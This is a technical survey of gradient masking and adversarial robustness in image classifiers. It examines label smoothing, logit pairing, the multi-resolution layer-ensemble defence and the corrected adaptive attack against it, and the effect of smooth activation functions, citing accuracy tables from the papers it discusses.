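The second term rewards larger gaps, while the first penalises them, so the best gap is finite. If all gaps are equal, setting the derivative to zero gives $M = \ln(1 + K(1-\alpha)/\alpha)$. With ten classes, $M$ is 4.5 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.75 for $\alpha = 0.9$. These values are close to the largest logits Fu and colleagues observed, about 4.5 and 0.7.

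*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argued that label smoothing makes networks more robust because it shrinks the difference between the gradients of the logits. It gives $1/\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_1$ as the minimum budget for a successful FGSM-like attack. But a linear approximation of the logits gives a minimum of $(z_y - z_j)/\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_1$. Label smoothing also shrinks the logit gap $z_y - z_j$, so a smaller gradient difference alone does not mean that the attacker needs a larger budget.

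Fu and colleagues put the claim to a broader test on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.9$, a much heavier dose than usual, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. They compared the smoothed network with one that had adversarial training:

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD on the logit difference | 74.10% | 50.73% |
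| MultiTargeted | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| Output Diversified Initialization | 0.15% | 49.13% |

Under ordinary PGD, a network trained with label smoothing scores more than 20 points higher than an adversarially trained one, but its accuracy drops sharply under stronger attacks. One of these, MultiTargeted, restarts PGD with a different target class each time. Another, Auto-PGD, adjusts its step size over 100 steps, and Output Diversified Initialization chooses starting points that already give very different logits. These attacks barely lower the adversarially trained network's accuracy further, which suggests that its accuracy under ordinary PGD is close to the true value.

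PGD on the logit difference bypasses the softmax but was hardly better than PGD on cross-entropy, so the masking must occur in the logits themselves. Recalibration would not have revealed it, because dividing the logits by any positive constant leaves the direction of the logit-difference gradient unchanged.

Fu and colleagues suggest that smoothing moves the points where logits cross farther apart, leaving fewer boundary points within the budget. But their result of 0.15% shows that almost every image still had one nearby. It seems more likely that the network learned to hold the logits near their finite targets around each image, which would leave little slope there. A better starting point or a larger step would then help the attack escape the flat region. This would explain why FGSM, with its single large step, lowered accuracy more than 20 small steps of PGD.

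The same masking can go unnoticed in adversarial training. *Guidance Through Surrogate* demonstrates this with Mask-AT, a deliberately flawed method that trains on FGSM examples with a large random start and smoothed labels. Mask-AT has high accuracy both on unaltered images and under PGD.

### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

Other methods restrain the logits directly. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a training penalty for differences between the logits of two inputs. Adversarial logit pairing compares an image with its adversarial version, while clean logit pairing compares two unaltered images. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. On ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%, which they reported as the best result at the time. Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating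 and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used a targeted attack, the kind the method was meant to withstand, to reduce the accuracy of a network trained with it to 0.6%.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested all three methods. They trained most of the networks themselves because Kannan and colleagues had not released models for the two methods that need less compute. The table compares accuracy under PGD with default settings to accuracy under the strongest PGD attack they ran. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

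| Training | MNIST, default | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training, half the images | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |

Plots of the loss around individual images showed many local peaks where an attack could get stuck. On MNIST, the default attack takes 40 steps of size 0.01 from one random start. Using 200 steps of size about 0.2, which is two-thirds of the perturbation budget, lowered the accuracy of logit squeezing from 70.6% to 39.0%. It took 10,000 random restarts to lower it to 5.0%. For some images, only a few of the restarts found an adversarial example.

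A gradient-free attack would have been misleading here. SPSA, which estimates gradients by comparing outputs at random nearby points, left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy. That is lower than under default PGD, a sign of masking, but still far above 5.0%. The loss surface was uneven, so an attack that sampled it without gradients could also get stuck.

Adversarial logit pairing kept some advantage. On CIFAR-10, it beat the best adversarially trained network by 3.4 percentage points under the strongest attack. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a released model's accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6%, and adding the logit pairing penalty to full adversarial training raised accuracy only from 16.3% to 16.5%. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether even these gains are real or come from the uneven loss surface.

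## Sensitivity of the final layer compared with intermediate layers

When a saturated softmax sets a masked model's loss gradient to zero, the layers before it can still respond to the pixels as strongly as ever. This numerical fault is separate from the finding that a perturbation built to fool a network's final classifier often leaves the true class readable from earlier layers. That finding concerns what one attack does to a network's features, and it appears in ordinary networks with usable gradients. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) built a defence on it.

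### Splitting the gradient at the logits

For a hidden layer with outputs $h$, the chain rule splits the loss gradient at the pixels into three factors:

$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial h}\right)^{\!\top} (p - y).$$

In the loss gradient, $\partial h/\partial x$ measures how strongly the hidden layer responds to the pixels, $\partial z/\partial h$ measures how strongly the logits respond to the hidden layer, and $p-y$ is probability minus label. A saturated softmax makes $p-y$ round to zero but does not change the other two factors. Because the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ also contains $p-y$, it vanishes at every hidden layer. Measuring a layer's sensitivity by this gradient would therefore make the whole network appear flat even though only the last step is.

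In the linear toy model, the gradient with respect to each pixel originally has magnitude 0.1 for the logit gap and about 0.00067 for the loss. Multiplying the logits by 100 raises the logit-gap gradient to 10 and lowers the loss gradient to 0, without moving the decision boundary.

The difference between logits is the right measure here, because the gradient of a single logit can be misleading. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the loss and its gradient unchanged, but can change the gradients of the individual logits arbitrarily. For example, if 100 times the value of the first pixel were added to every logit, each logit would look extremely sensitive to that pixel, but no prediction would change.

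*Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) describes an attack in which confidence in the wrong class reached 100% after a couple of iterations, while the largest logit kept growing.

The split only helps when the masking happens at or after the logits, as it does in distilled networks and in squeezed models. If the hidden units saturate instead, $\partial h/\partial x$ is itself close to zero. Ordinary networks can show some of this saturation too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled the brightness of images up from black and found that the top-class logit and the outputs of intermediate layers in an Inception network levelled off well before full brightness. But brightness is only one direction in pixel space, and an attacker may find a steeper one.

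### Measuring hidden layers directly

There seems to be no published layer-by-layer comparison of masked and unmasked networks. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) come closest in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, which compares ordinary training with adversarial training. They split each network at a hidden layer into a lower part $h$ and an upper part $g$, so that $f(x) = g(h(x))$. They ran PGD on the upper part alone, adding the perturbation to the hidden layer's outputs. They scaled the perturbation budget at each layer to the average size of the change that adversarial images caused there.

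In the adversarially trained networks, the upper parts were less robust than the whole network. Their accuracy generally fell when they started at deeper layers, but recovered somewhat in the last layers. Kumari and colleagues also estimated local sensitivity, the largest change in output relative to the change in input among nearby points. Adversarial training lowered this sensitivity for the whole network but had no consistent effect on the upper parts.

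This is less alarming than it sounds. An attacker who can write any values into a hidden layer has more freedom than one who can only change pixels, because many hidden perturbations have no small pixel change that produces them. The sensitivity of the whole is at most the product of the two parts' sensitivities,

$$L_f \leq L_g \cdot L_h,$$

and it can be far below that limit. A network can therefore be robust with a fragile upper part if the lower part never produces the harmful inputs.

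Kumari and colleagues' attack supports this reading. It finds a harmful change at a hidden layer, searches for pixels that produce it, and repeats. It reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 47.46%, about the same as ten steps of PGD (47.41%). On MNIST it was slightly stronger than 100 steps of PGD, reducing accuracy to 90.78% instead of 92.52%. Training against hidden-layer perturbations seemed more useful than the attack. A short fine-tuning with both pixel and hidden-layer perturbations gave 53.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, compared with 46.19% after the same amount of ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. Random noise at the hidden layer gave no such gain (46.41%).

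*Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (2020) measures how much each layer adds to the damage from an attack. It takes a layer's features for an adversarial image, uses a generator network to turn them back into an image, and gives that image to the classifier. A layer's vulnerability is the drop in accuracy from the previous layer. The measure depends on the quality of the reconstruction, because errors by the generator would also count as vulnerability.

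### Reading the class from earlier layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan took a ResNet152 image classifier pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. They then froze it and trained a linear probe, a single linear layer that predicts the class, on the outputs of each layer. On unaltered images, the probes became more accurate from layer to layer.

The attack targeted the full classifier, perturbing 128 images within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 so that it would assign each one a chosen wrong class. Probes at the network's layers then classified the attacked images. Their accuracy fell only slightly at most layers but collapsed in the last few, which were also the only layers where the probability of the target class rose. For example, if the attack made the classifier label a dog as a car, the probes at most layers would usually still identify a dog.

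Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked each probe directly and recorded the effect on all the others. In each case they plotted in detail, ranging from the first layer to the last, the attacked layer's accuracy fell to 0%. Attacks on early layers mostly fooled early layers, and the same held for the middle and end of the network. They call this "adversarial layer de-correlation".

*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Siddiqui and Breuel, 2021) instead locates the weakness in the early layers. Siddiqui and Breuel retrained different portions of VGG and ResNet classifiers on adversarial and ordinary data and found that retraining the later layers alone was not enough for robustness. Attacks also changed the outputs of early layers in a statistically detectable way, and later layers could not classify those outputs consistently. This is compatible with the probe result,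 because a perturbation can shift the early layers' features by an amount that an early probe tolerates, then grow into an error in later layers. A linear probe can still find the class "dog" in the middle layers even if those layers aren't working properly.

### Fooling several layers at once

Most of the grid tests whether an attack on one layer transfers to another. An attack on the last layer is not designed to fool the tenth, so the tenth layer's accuracy under that attack is weak evidence of how it would withstand a direct one. The grid's diagonal, where each probe is tested against the attack aimed at it, is more informative, and accuracy there falls to zero. A defence's robustness depends on whether a single perturbation within the budget can fool enough layers at once.

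The toy model gives a rough idea of how much effect an attack loses when it is computed on one score and applied to another. Two linear scores are computed from the same 784 pixels, each with weights of plus or minus 0.1 and a gap of 5, but the signs of their weights agree on only half of the pixels. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 against the first score reduces its gap from 5 to −2.8 and leaves the second at exactly 5. By the grid's standard, these two scores are perfectly decorrelated.

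An attacker can fool both scores by using the 392 pixels where their signs agree and dividing the rest evenly between them. Each gap then shrinks by $39.2\,\epsilon$, so both scores fail at a budget of about 0.128, twice the 0.064 needed for one score. Adding a third score whose signs are independent of the first two does not raise the required budget, because each gap still shrinks by $39.2\,\epsilon$ if every pixel moves in the direction that shrinks at least two of the three gaps.

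Decorrelation therefore gives some real robustness, but much less than one might infer from the unchanged second score. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found roughly three groups of layers, and real layers are neither linear nor independent, so a doubling of the required perturbation is only a rough estimate. Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_\infty$ attack changed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's answer with an average perturbation of 0.013, and twice that is still below 8/255, or 0.031.

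Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, had already shown how far an attacker can move hidden features. Their attack ignores the class labels. It takes a source image $x_s$ and a guide image $x_g$ from another class, and looks for an image near the source whose features at layer $k$ match those of the guide:

$$\min_{x}\; \|\phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_s\|_\infty < \delta,$$

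where $\phi_k$ computes the outputs of layer $k$. They mostly used a budget $\delta$ of 10/255 and an ImageNet classifier called CaffeNet.

When the second fully connected layer (FC7) was the target, CaffeNet gave the altered image the guide's class in 95% of 100 random source-guide pairs and never gave it the source's class. Other networks gave the guide's class 97% to 100% of the time. At FC7, the distance between the altered image's features and the guide's was on average 12% of the original distance between source and guide. Like the features of natural images, the altered features lay among the guide's nearest neighbours and fitted the local distribution there. Examples made only to produce a wrong label did not fit the local distribution in this way.

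This attack also explains why the three-way split in the grid is less protective than it looks. If an attacker makes layer $k$ output exactly what it outputs for the guide, every later layer will also output what it does for the guide. Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from the features and found that the internal representations generally began to resemble the guide's at the targeted layer and continued to do so in later layers. An attack on a linear probe does much less, because it only pushes the features across that probe's boundary, in a direction that the next layer may hardly use.

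Feature matching is less effective at early layers than at later ones. At the second convolutional layer, the same budget of 10/255 closed only about a third of the distance to the guide. This might give some protection to an ensemble that includes early layers. However, early probes are also the least accurate on unaltered images, and fooling a probe is easier than copying another image's features. Sabour and colleagues also had to raise the budget for some low-resolution images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 until traces of the guide became visible, so the ease of the attack on ImageNet doesn't carry over directly to the datasets in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's work.

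The effect depends little on training. In a CaffeNet with random orthogonal weights, the attack brought the FC7 features as close to the guide's as it did in the trained network. Local slopes alone also do not explain the effect. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image, the attack closed at most about a fifth of the distance to the guide's features.

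Hidden features can help attackers as well as defenders, and later attacks use them against defended models. *FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) reports stronger adversarial examples than earlier methods, even against various defences. According to *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), another attack, LAFEAT, uses the gradients of hidden features to get past adversarially trained networks more often than conventional attacks do.

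### A defence that combines layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence has three parts:

1. The network receives four versions of each image at once, with resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side. The defence adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour.
2. Linear probes read a class prediction from the intermediate layers.
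3. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. The defence can also combine several such networks with the same rule.

The small, constant movements of the human eye inspired the inputs. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Both are several times the attacker's budget of 0.031.

Averaging logits would be a poor way to combine the layers, because an attacker could make one layer produce an enormous logit that outweighs the other layers. CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's largest logit from all of that predictor's logits. It then subtracts, for each class, the largest value that any predictor gives that class. The final score for a class is the median of the resulting values across predictors, or the $k$-th highest when the predictors are layers of unequal quality. The idea comes from auctions in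 which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so that a single very high bid cannot set the price.

In the example below, the attack makes only the final layer misclassify an image of a dog. Each cell gives the logit before and after the two subtractions.

| Predictor | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 5 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 1 → −4 |
| Middle layer | 6 → 0 | 3 → −1 | 2 → −4 |
| Final layer | 0 → −20 | 1 → −17 | 20 → 0 |
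| Mean of the original logits | 3.67 | 2.33 | 7.67 |
| CrossMax score (median) | 0 | −1 | −4 |

The predicted class is the car under the mean and the dog under CrossMax. But CrossMax also affects the gradient. In this example, a small change to any of the final layer's logits changes none of the CrossMax scores, so an attacker gets no gradient through that layer. As the attack proceeds, a different layer may start to supply the median, and the gradient then changes direction abruptly. The scores don't jump as the outputs of k-WTA do, but a gradient-based attack still has to follow a surface with many kinks and fresh noise added to it.

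The order of the subtractions strongly affects accuracy. With ten separately trained ResNet18 networks and a budget of 4/255, CrossMax kept 22% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same rule kept 4% without the subtractions and 0% with their order reversed.

### The claimed accuracy

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed suite of attacks, using the version for randomised models. The table gives accuracy for ResNet152 networks without adversarial training, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

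| Version | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy multi-resolution input only | 89.17% | 41.44% | 65.70% | 25.00% |
| Three checkpoints of one training run | 91.06% | 67.97% | 66.63% | 47.66% |
| Layers of one network | 87.14% | 53.12% | 65.71% | 46.29% |
| Layers of three networks | 90.20% | 71.88% | 67.71% | 48.16% |

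The best adversarially trained models at the time scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Light adversarial training raised the defence's scores to 78.13% and 51.28%. The CIFAR-10 results come from 128 test images, so sampling error alone is about 8 percentage points either way.

The second row should have raised suspicion. Its three predictors are the same network after each of the last three passes through the training data, at a very low learning rate. They must be nearly identical, so a perturbation that fools one should usually fool the others. Yet combining them added 26 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, an effect whose strength Fort and Lakshminarayanan call somewhat surprising. It seems much more likely that CrossMax confused the attack than that three near-copies moved the decision boundary far enough from the data to explain the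 gain.

The same results also include lower accuracies for the individual attacks in the suite. On CIFAR-10, one attack reduced accuracy for the layers of one network to 43.75%, below the reported 53.12%. The likely cause is randomness, since the network may misclassify an altered image once and then classify it correctly when Fort and Lakshminarayanan feed it back with new noise. Scoring a random defence on fresh noise is fair if the attacker also uses expectation over transformation.

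They checked for masking on CIFAR-100, with light adversarial training, by replacing the $k$-th highest value with a mean. Robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%, and because it did not collapse, they took this as a sign that the rule was not masking gradients. This is weak evidence against masking, since a 19-point drop is large and the noisy inputs, another possible source of masking, seem to have stayed in place throughout.

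Fort and Lakshminarayanan propose that a model whose adversarial examples make sense to people will also be robust. When they followed their model's gradient for 400 steps, a cloud turned into a snowy mountain and a plain grey image turned into a recognisable apple, whereas an ordinary network gives noise. These images show that the gradients carry information about the classes, but an attack within the usual limit of 8/255 may still get stuck. The changes to existing images were as large as 128/255, sixteen times that limit, and much of the noise in the gradient can cancel over hundreds of steps.

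### The adaptive attack and its bug

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, tested the defence three months later and concluded that it was not robust. They attributed the severe masking to the combination of randomness and the ensembling rule. The loss surface around an image was full of spikes. They also ran a unit test of whether an attack could find an adversarial example known to exist. The pass rate was only 60%, which is too low for the attack to give a trustworthy robust accuracy.

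Their adaptive attack refines a perturbation over many rounds:

1. Run PGD on the image with a budget of 8/255.
2. Start the next round from the image that the last round produced, so that progress accumulates.
3. Repeat for up to 20 rounds, always measuring the budget from the original image.

The first published version got the last of these wrong. Fort (2025) found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the code measured the budget from the start of each round instead. The perturbation reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and 20 rounds could take it to 160/255. The near-zero accuracies in that version were therefore meaningless. Zhang and his co-author Florian Tramèr acknowledged the mistake in December 2024, and a corrected version followed in February 2025 under the title *Evaluating the Robustness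 of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*.

With the bug fixed, the attack lowered accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100 at the proper budget of 8/255, so most of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking. The remaining accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but it is higher than the 0% that an ordinary network usually keeps at this budget, which fits the idea that fooling several layers at once is harder.

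Fort objects that Zhang and colleagues attacked a quick demonstration from a public notebook. He ran a properly bounded adaptive attack on a stronger version, which combines all 54 layers of the ResNet152, and reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. Even if this result is confirmed, it is less than half the accuracy originally claimed and about half that of the best adversarially trained model. Nobody else seems to have tested the 54-layer version.

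He also argues that some successful attacks should not count. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images with a short list of classes, and most people chose the same wrong answers as the model, a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of the sea. CIFAR-100 images are only 32 pixels wide, so it is plausible that a change of 8/255 sometimes alters what a person sees. But two images with a restricted choice of answers aren't enough to estimate how often this happens. That would require a random sample of attacked images along with the originals, since some of those may be hard to recognise too. If such attacks were excluded, they would also have to be excluded for the adversarially trained models on the leaderboard.

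## Activation functions that improve adversarial training

Each round of adversarial training uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to find adversarial examples, then the gradient with respect to the weights to learn from them. An activation function that makes either gradient more accurate can therefore make the trained network more robust without hiding gradients from an attacker. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) argues that the ReLU makes both gradients worse because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 where its input $h$ crosses zero.

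### The kink in the ReLU

At $h=-0.01$ a ReLU has a slope of 0, so the attack ignores the unit even if a tiny change to the pixels would turn it on. At $h=0.01$ the slope is 1. Xie and colleagues replaced this slope with that of a smooth function, Parametric Softplus:

$$f(h) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{\alpha h}), \qquad f'(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha h}}.$$

With $\alpha = 10$, the slope is 0.475 at $h = -0.01$ and 0.525 at $h = 0.01$. This slope is in effect an average of the ReLU's slope over nearby values of $h$. The successful attack on k-WTA similarly averaged gradients over nearby images.

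The networks were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet against a one-step attack with a random start and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The forward pass always used the ReLU, and only the slope in the backward pass changed. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under a 200-step PGD attack.

| Where training used the smooth slope | Unaltered | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
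| Finding adversarial examples | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four are ordinary ReLU networks after training, so the differences between them must come from their learned weights. Attackers make the same substitution in BPDA, but here the defender makes it during training.

The smooth slope also helps attackers. When Xie and colleagues used it in place of ReLU's slope in a one-step attack, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ReLU network fell from 16.9% to 12.9%, and that of an adversarially trained one fell from 48.7% to 48.0%. ReLU therefore causes a little gradient masking.

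More computation during training improved robustness less than an activation function with a smooth slope did. Training with a two-step attack added only 0.6 points of robust accuracy. Training for twice as long raised accuracy on unaltered images by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

### Smooth activations in both passes

Also using Parametric Softplus in the forward pass raised robust accuracy from 36.9% to 38.7%. The other smooth functions did better. SiLU, $h\,\sigma(h)$, did best, with 42.3% accuracy under PGD and 69.7% on unaltered images.

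Unlike the ReLU, these functions also respond to negative inputs, so Xie and colleagues built a smooth function that stays at zero for them. It reached 40.3%, so smoothness is more likely the cause of the improvement. Results for the ELU and CELU support this. The ELU returns $h$ for positive inputs and $\alpha(e^h-1)$ for negative ones, so it has a kink at zero unless $\alpha=1$. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 makes its slope jump by 1 there, as the ReLU's does, and lowered robust accuracy from 41.1% to 33.2%, almost exactly the ReLU's level. The CELU uses $\alpha(e^{h/\alpha}-1)$ for negative inputs, which levels off at the same value but has no kink, and the same change in $\alpha$ lowered its accuracy by only half a point.

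Tripling the network's depth helped less than replacing its ReLUs with SiLUs. A ResNet-152 with ReLUs reached 39.4%, less than the ResNet-50 with SiLUs. The largest network they trained, an EfficientNet-L1 with SiLUs, reached 58.6%, while the previous best network, by Qin and colleagues, reached 47.0%. That difference is weak evidence about the effect of smoothness, because the earlier network already used Softplus, which is also smooth, and had a weaker architecture.

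The SiLU network's results were consistent with useful gradients. Its accuracy under 5, 10, 50 and 200 steps of PGD was 48.7%, 43.7%, 42.7% and 42.3%. Doubling the perturbation budget lowered its accuracy by more than 25 points, but made almost no difference to the squeezed models. A budget of 16/255 defeated it completely. However, the ImageNet results depend on PGD alone, with no gradient-free attack and no loss based on logit differences.

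On CIFAR-10, where Xie and colleagues did use AutoAttack, the gains were much smaller, from 0.7 points for the GELU (a close relative of the SiLU) to 2.3 for Softplus. The SiLU and the ELU did worse than the ReLU, and their error on the training images was also higher, by 4.1 and 10.6 points. The change of dataset may matter as much as the change of attack, but smooth activations don't always improve robustness.

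A smooth activation makes the pixel gradient more informative, so the network trains on stronger adversarial examples, though an attacker can use the same gradient. In the masked models, a saturated softmax or a squashed output makes the gradient uninformative, and most of the networks that relied on one had never trained against an attack. Adversarial training is not enough on its own, since some of the k-WTA networks used it too, but with gradients that were already failing to find strong examples.

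### Curvature and overfitting

Adversarial training often overfits. After a certain point, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) connect this overfitting to the activation function's curvature, which they define as the largest value of its second derivative.

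Their theoretical motivation is a bound on the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation $\delta$ that changes the answer of a two-class network. If $c$ is the size of the logit, $g$ its gradient and $\nu$ the logit's largest curvature in any direction, then

$$\|\delta\| \geq \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

With $c = \|g\| = 1$, the bound is close to 1 when $\nu$ is close to 0, and 0.5 when $\nu = 4$. So lower curvature guarantees more robustness, but only if the logit and its slope stay the same.

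The experiments used CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, ten steps of PGD for training, and 20 steps with five restarts for testing. The table gives accuracy under attack. The last column is for the checkpoint that did best on held-out validation images.

| Activation | Training images | Test images, end of training | Test images, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT, $h\tanh(h)$ | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% |
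| ReLU | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% |
| GELU | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% |
| Mish | 57.00% | 49.18% | 49.62% |
| SiLU | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |

Curvature falls across the smooth activations from LiSHT to the SiLU, and the gap between training and test accuracy shrinks sharply with it, but almost entirely because training accuracy falls. The ReLU network is still the best if training stops at the right moment. On CIFAR-100, where overfitting is worse, low curvature was a useful replacement for early stopping. The SiLU network finished at 24.29% and the ReLU network at 18.81%, although their best checkpoints were nearly equal, at 25.82% for the SiLU and 25.91% for the ReLU.

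Smoothness was not necessary for this effect. A leaky ReLU has a positive slope instead of zero for negative inputs, and it still has a kink if that slope is below 1. With a slope of 0.5, the gap was 4 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary ReLU, and test accuracy was slightly lower. Singla and colleagues also varied the curvature of one smooth function, $h\,\sigma(\beta h)$. Raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 10 widened the gap from under 2 points to almost 39, but it also raised test accuracy at the end of training from 45.24% to 50.63%. Low curvature therefore reduces overfitting but can also cause underfitting. Many of these differences between activations are about a point, which is too small to rank them on PGD results alone.

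Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, recommend high but finite curvature instead. They first varied the activation in ordinarily trained networks and measured the effect with deliberately weak attacks, since strong ones would have reduced every network to zero. They then built a function, PSSiLU, with two learned parameters that the whole network shares:

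$$f(h) = \frac{h\,(\sigma(\alpha h)-\beta)}{1-\beta}.$$

Here $\alpha$ controls the curvature, and $\beta$ lets the unit give a positive output for large negative inputs. These are the AutoAttack results for adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031:

| Activation | CIFAR-10 only | With 6 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 45.98% | 59.27% |
| Softplus | 44.41% | 49.14% |
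| Softplus, learned curvature | 46.68% | 60.94% |
| SiLU | 47.51% | 55.10% |
| SiLU, learned curvature | 47.03% | 60.37% |
| PSSiLU | 48.26% | 61.96% |

PSSiLU's 2.69-point gain over ReLU with synthetic data held up under a strong set of attacks. Adding the synthetic images gave the ReLU network a much larger gain of 13 points. On the smaller ResNet-18, PSSiLU's gain was 4.54 points with the synthetic images and only 0.12 without them. The amount of data may also explain why the two papers disagree about curvature, since low curvature limits overfitting when there is little data, while the larger network benefits from fitting more closely when there is plenty.

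Learning the curvature of Softplus or the SiLU doesn't let a network compute more functions, so it can't provide the greater expressiveness to which Dai and colleagues credit part of the gain. Since $h\,\sigma(\beta h)$ equals the SiLU of $\beta h$, divided by $\beta$, a network can switch from one curvature to another without changing any output by rescaling its weights and biases. The same is true of Softplus. The two Softplus networks in the table could therefore have computed the same functions, but they ended up almost 12 points apart. The curvature must have changed which weights training found, as a training temperature can. PSSiLU has a separate parameter, also called $\beta$, which it learned to set to about zero, leaving a SiLU with a learned curvature.

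A more recent comparison favours the ReLU. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives on CIFAR-10 in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, using two learning-rate schedules and adversarial training examples of three strengths. Most alternatives beat the ReLU either on unaltered images or under attack, but none did both.

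Dang and colleagues' test was too weak to settle the matter. Their main result, 67.96%, is accuracy under FGSM, an attack that Fu and colleagues' label-smoothed network also resisted without being robust. Dang and colleagues used label smoothing too, and they added random noise to the test images to disrupt the perturbations. An attacker who knows about the noise can average over it.

### Amplifying and attenuating activations

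Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, leave the activation function alone and rescale its outputs. Their module, A3, usually sits after the last block of an adversarially trained network and works as follows:

1. Average each channel of the activations $z$ over the image, and use a small learned matrix to turn these averages into a mask $m$, with a value close to 0 or 1 for each channel.
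2. Add up the absolute activations over all channels to get $s_1$, and over the channels in the mask to get $s_2$.
3. Compute $f = \ln(1+s_2)/\ln(1+s_1)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The scale $S$ is $f$ for channels in the mask and $1-f$ for the rest.
4. Predict from the attenuated activations, $z(1-S)$.

Training also computes amplified activations, $z(1+S)$, as a negative example. One extra loss term penalises the network when the attenuated version does worse on an adversarial image than the amplified version. Another pulls the attenuated logits for the original and adversarial images together and pushes them away from the amplified logits.

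If $s_1 = 1000$ and $s_2 = 100$, then $f$ is 0.67, so channels in the mask shrink to a third of their size and the others to two-thirds. Because this happens just before the final layer, it also makes the logits smaller, which is partly like raising the softmax temperature. Average confidence in correct answers on unaltered images was 84% without the module and 71% with it.

The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For the middle row, Gonçalves and colleagues trained the network with the module and then switched the module off.

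| Network | Unaltered | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 85.04% | 49.12% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 51.62% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 84.37% | 58.66% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

Switching the module on adds 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.7 under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the improvement under PGD is therefore gradient masking. The softmax probably causes it, because most of the improvement disappears when the attack uses a loss on logit differences. With the module off, 2.4 points of the 3-point gain under AutoAttack remain, so they come from how the network trained.

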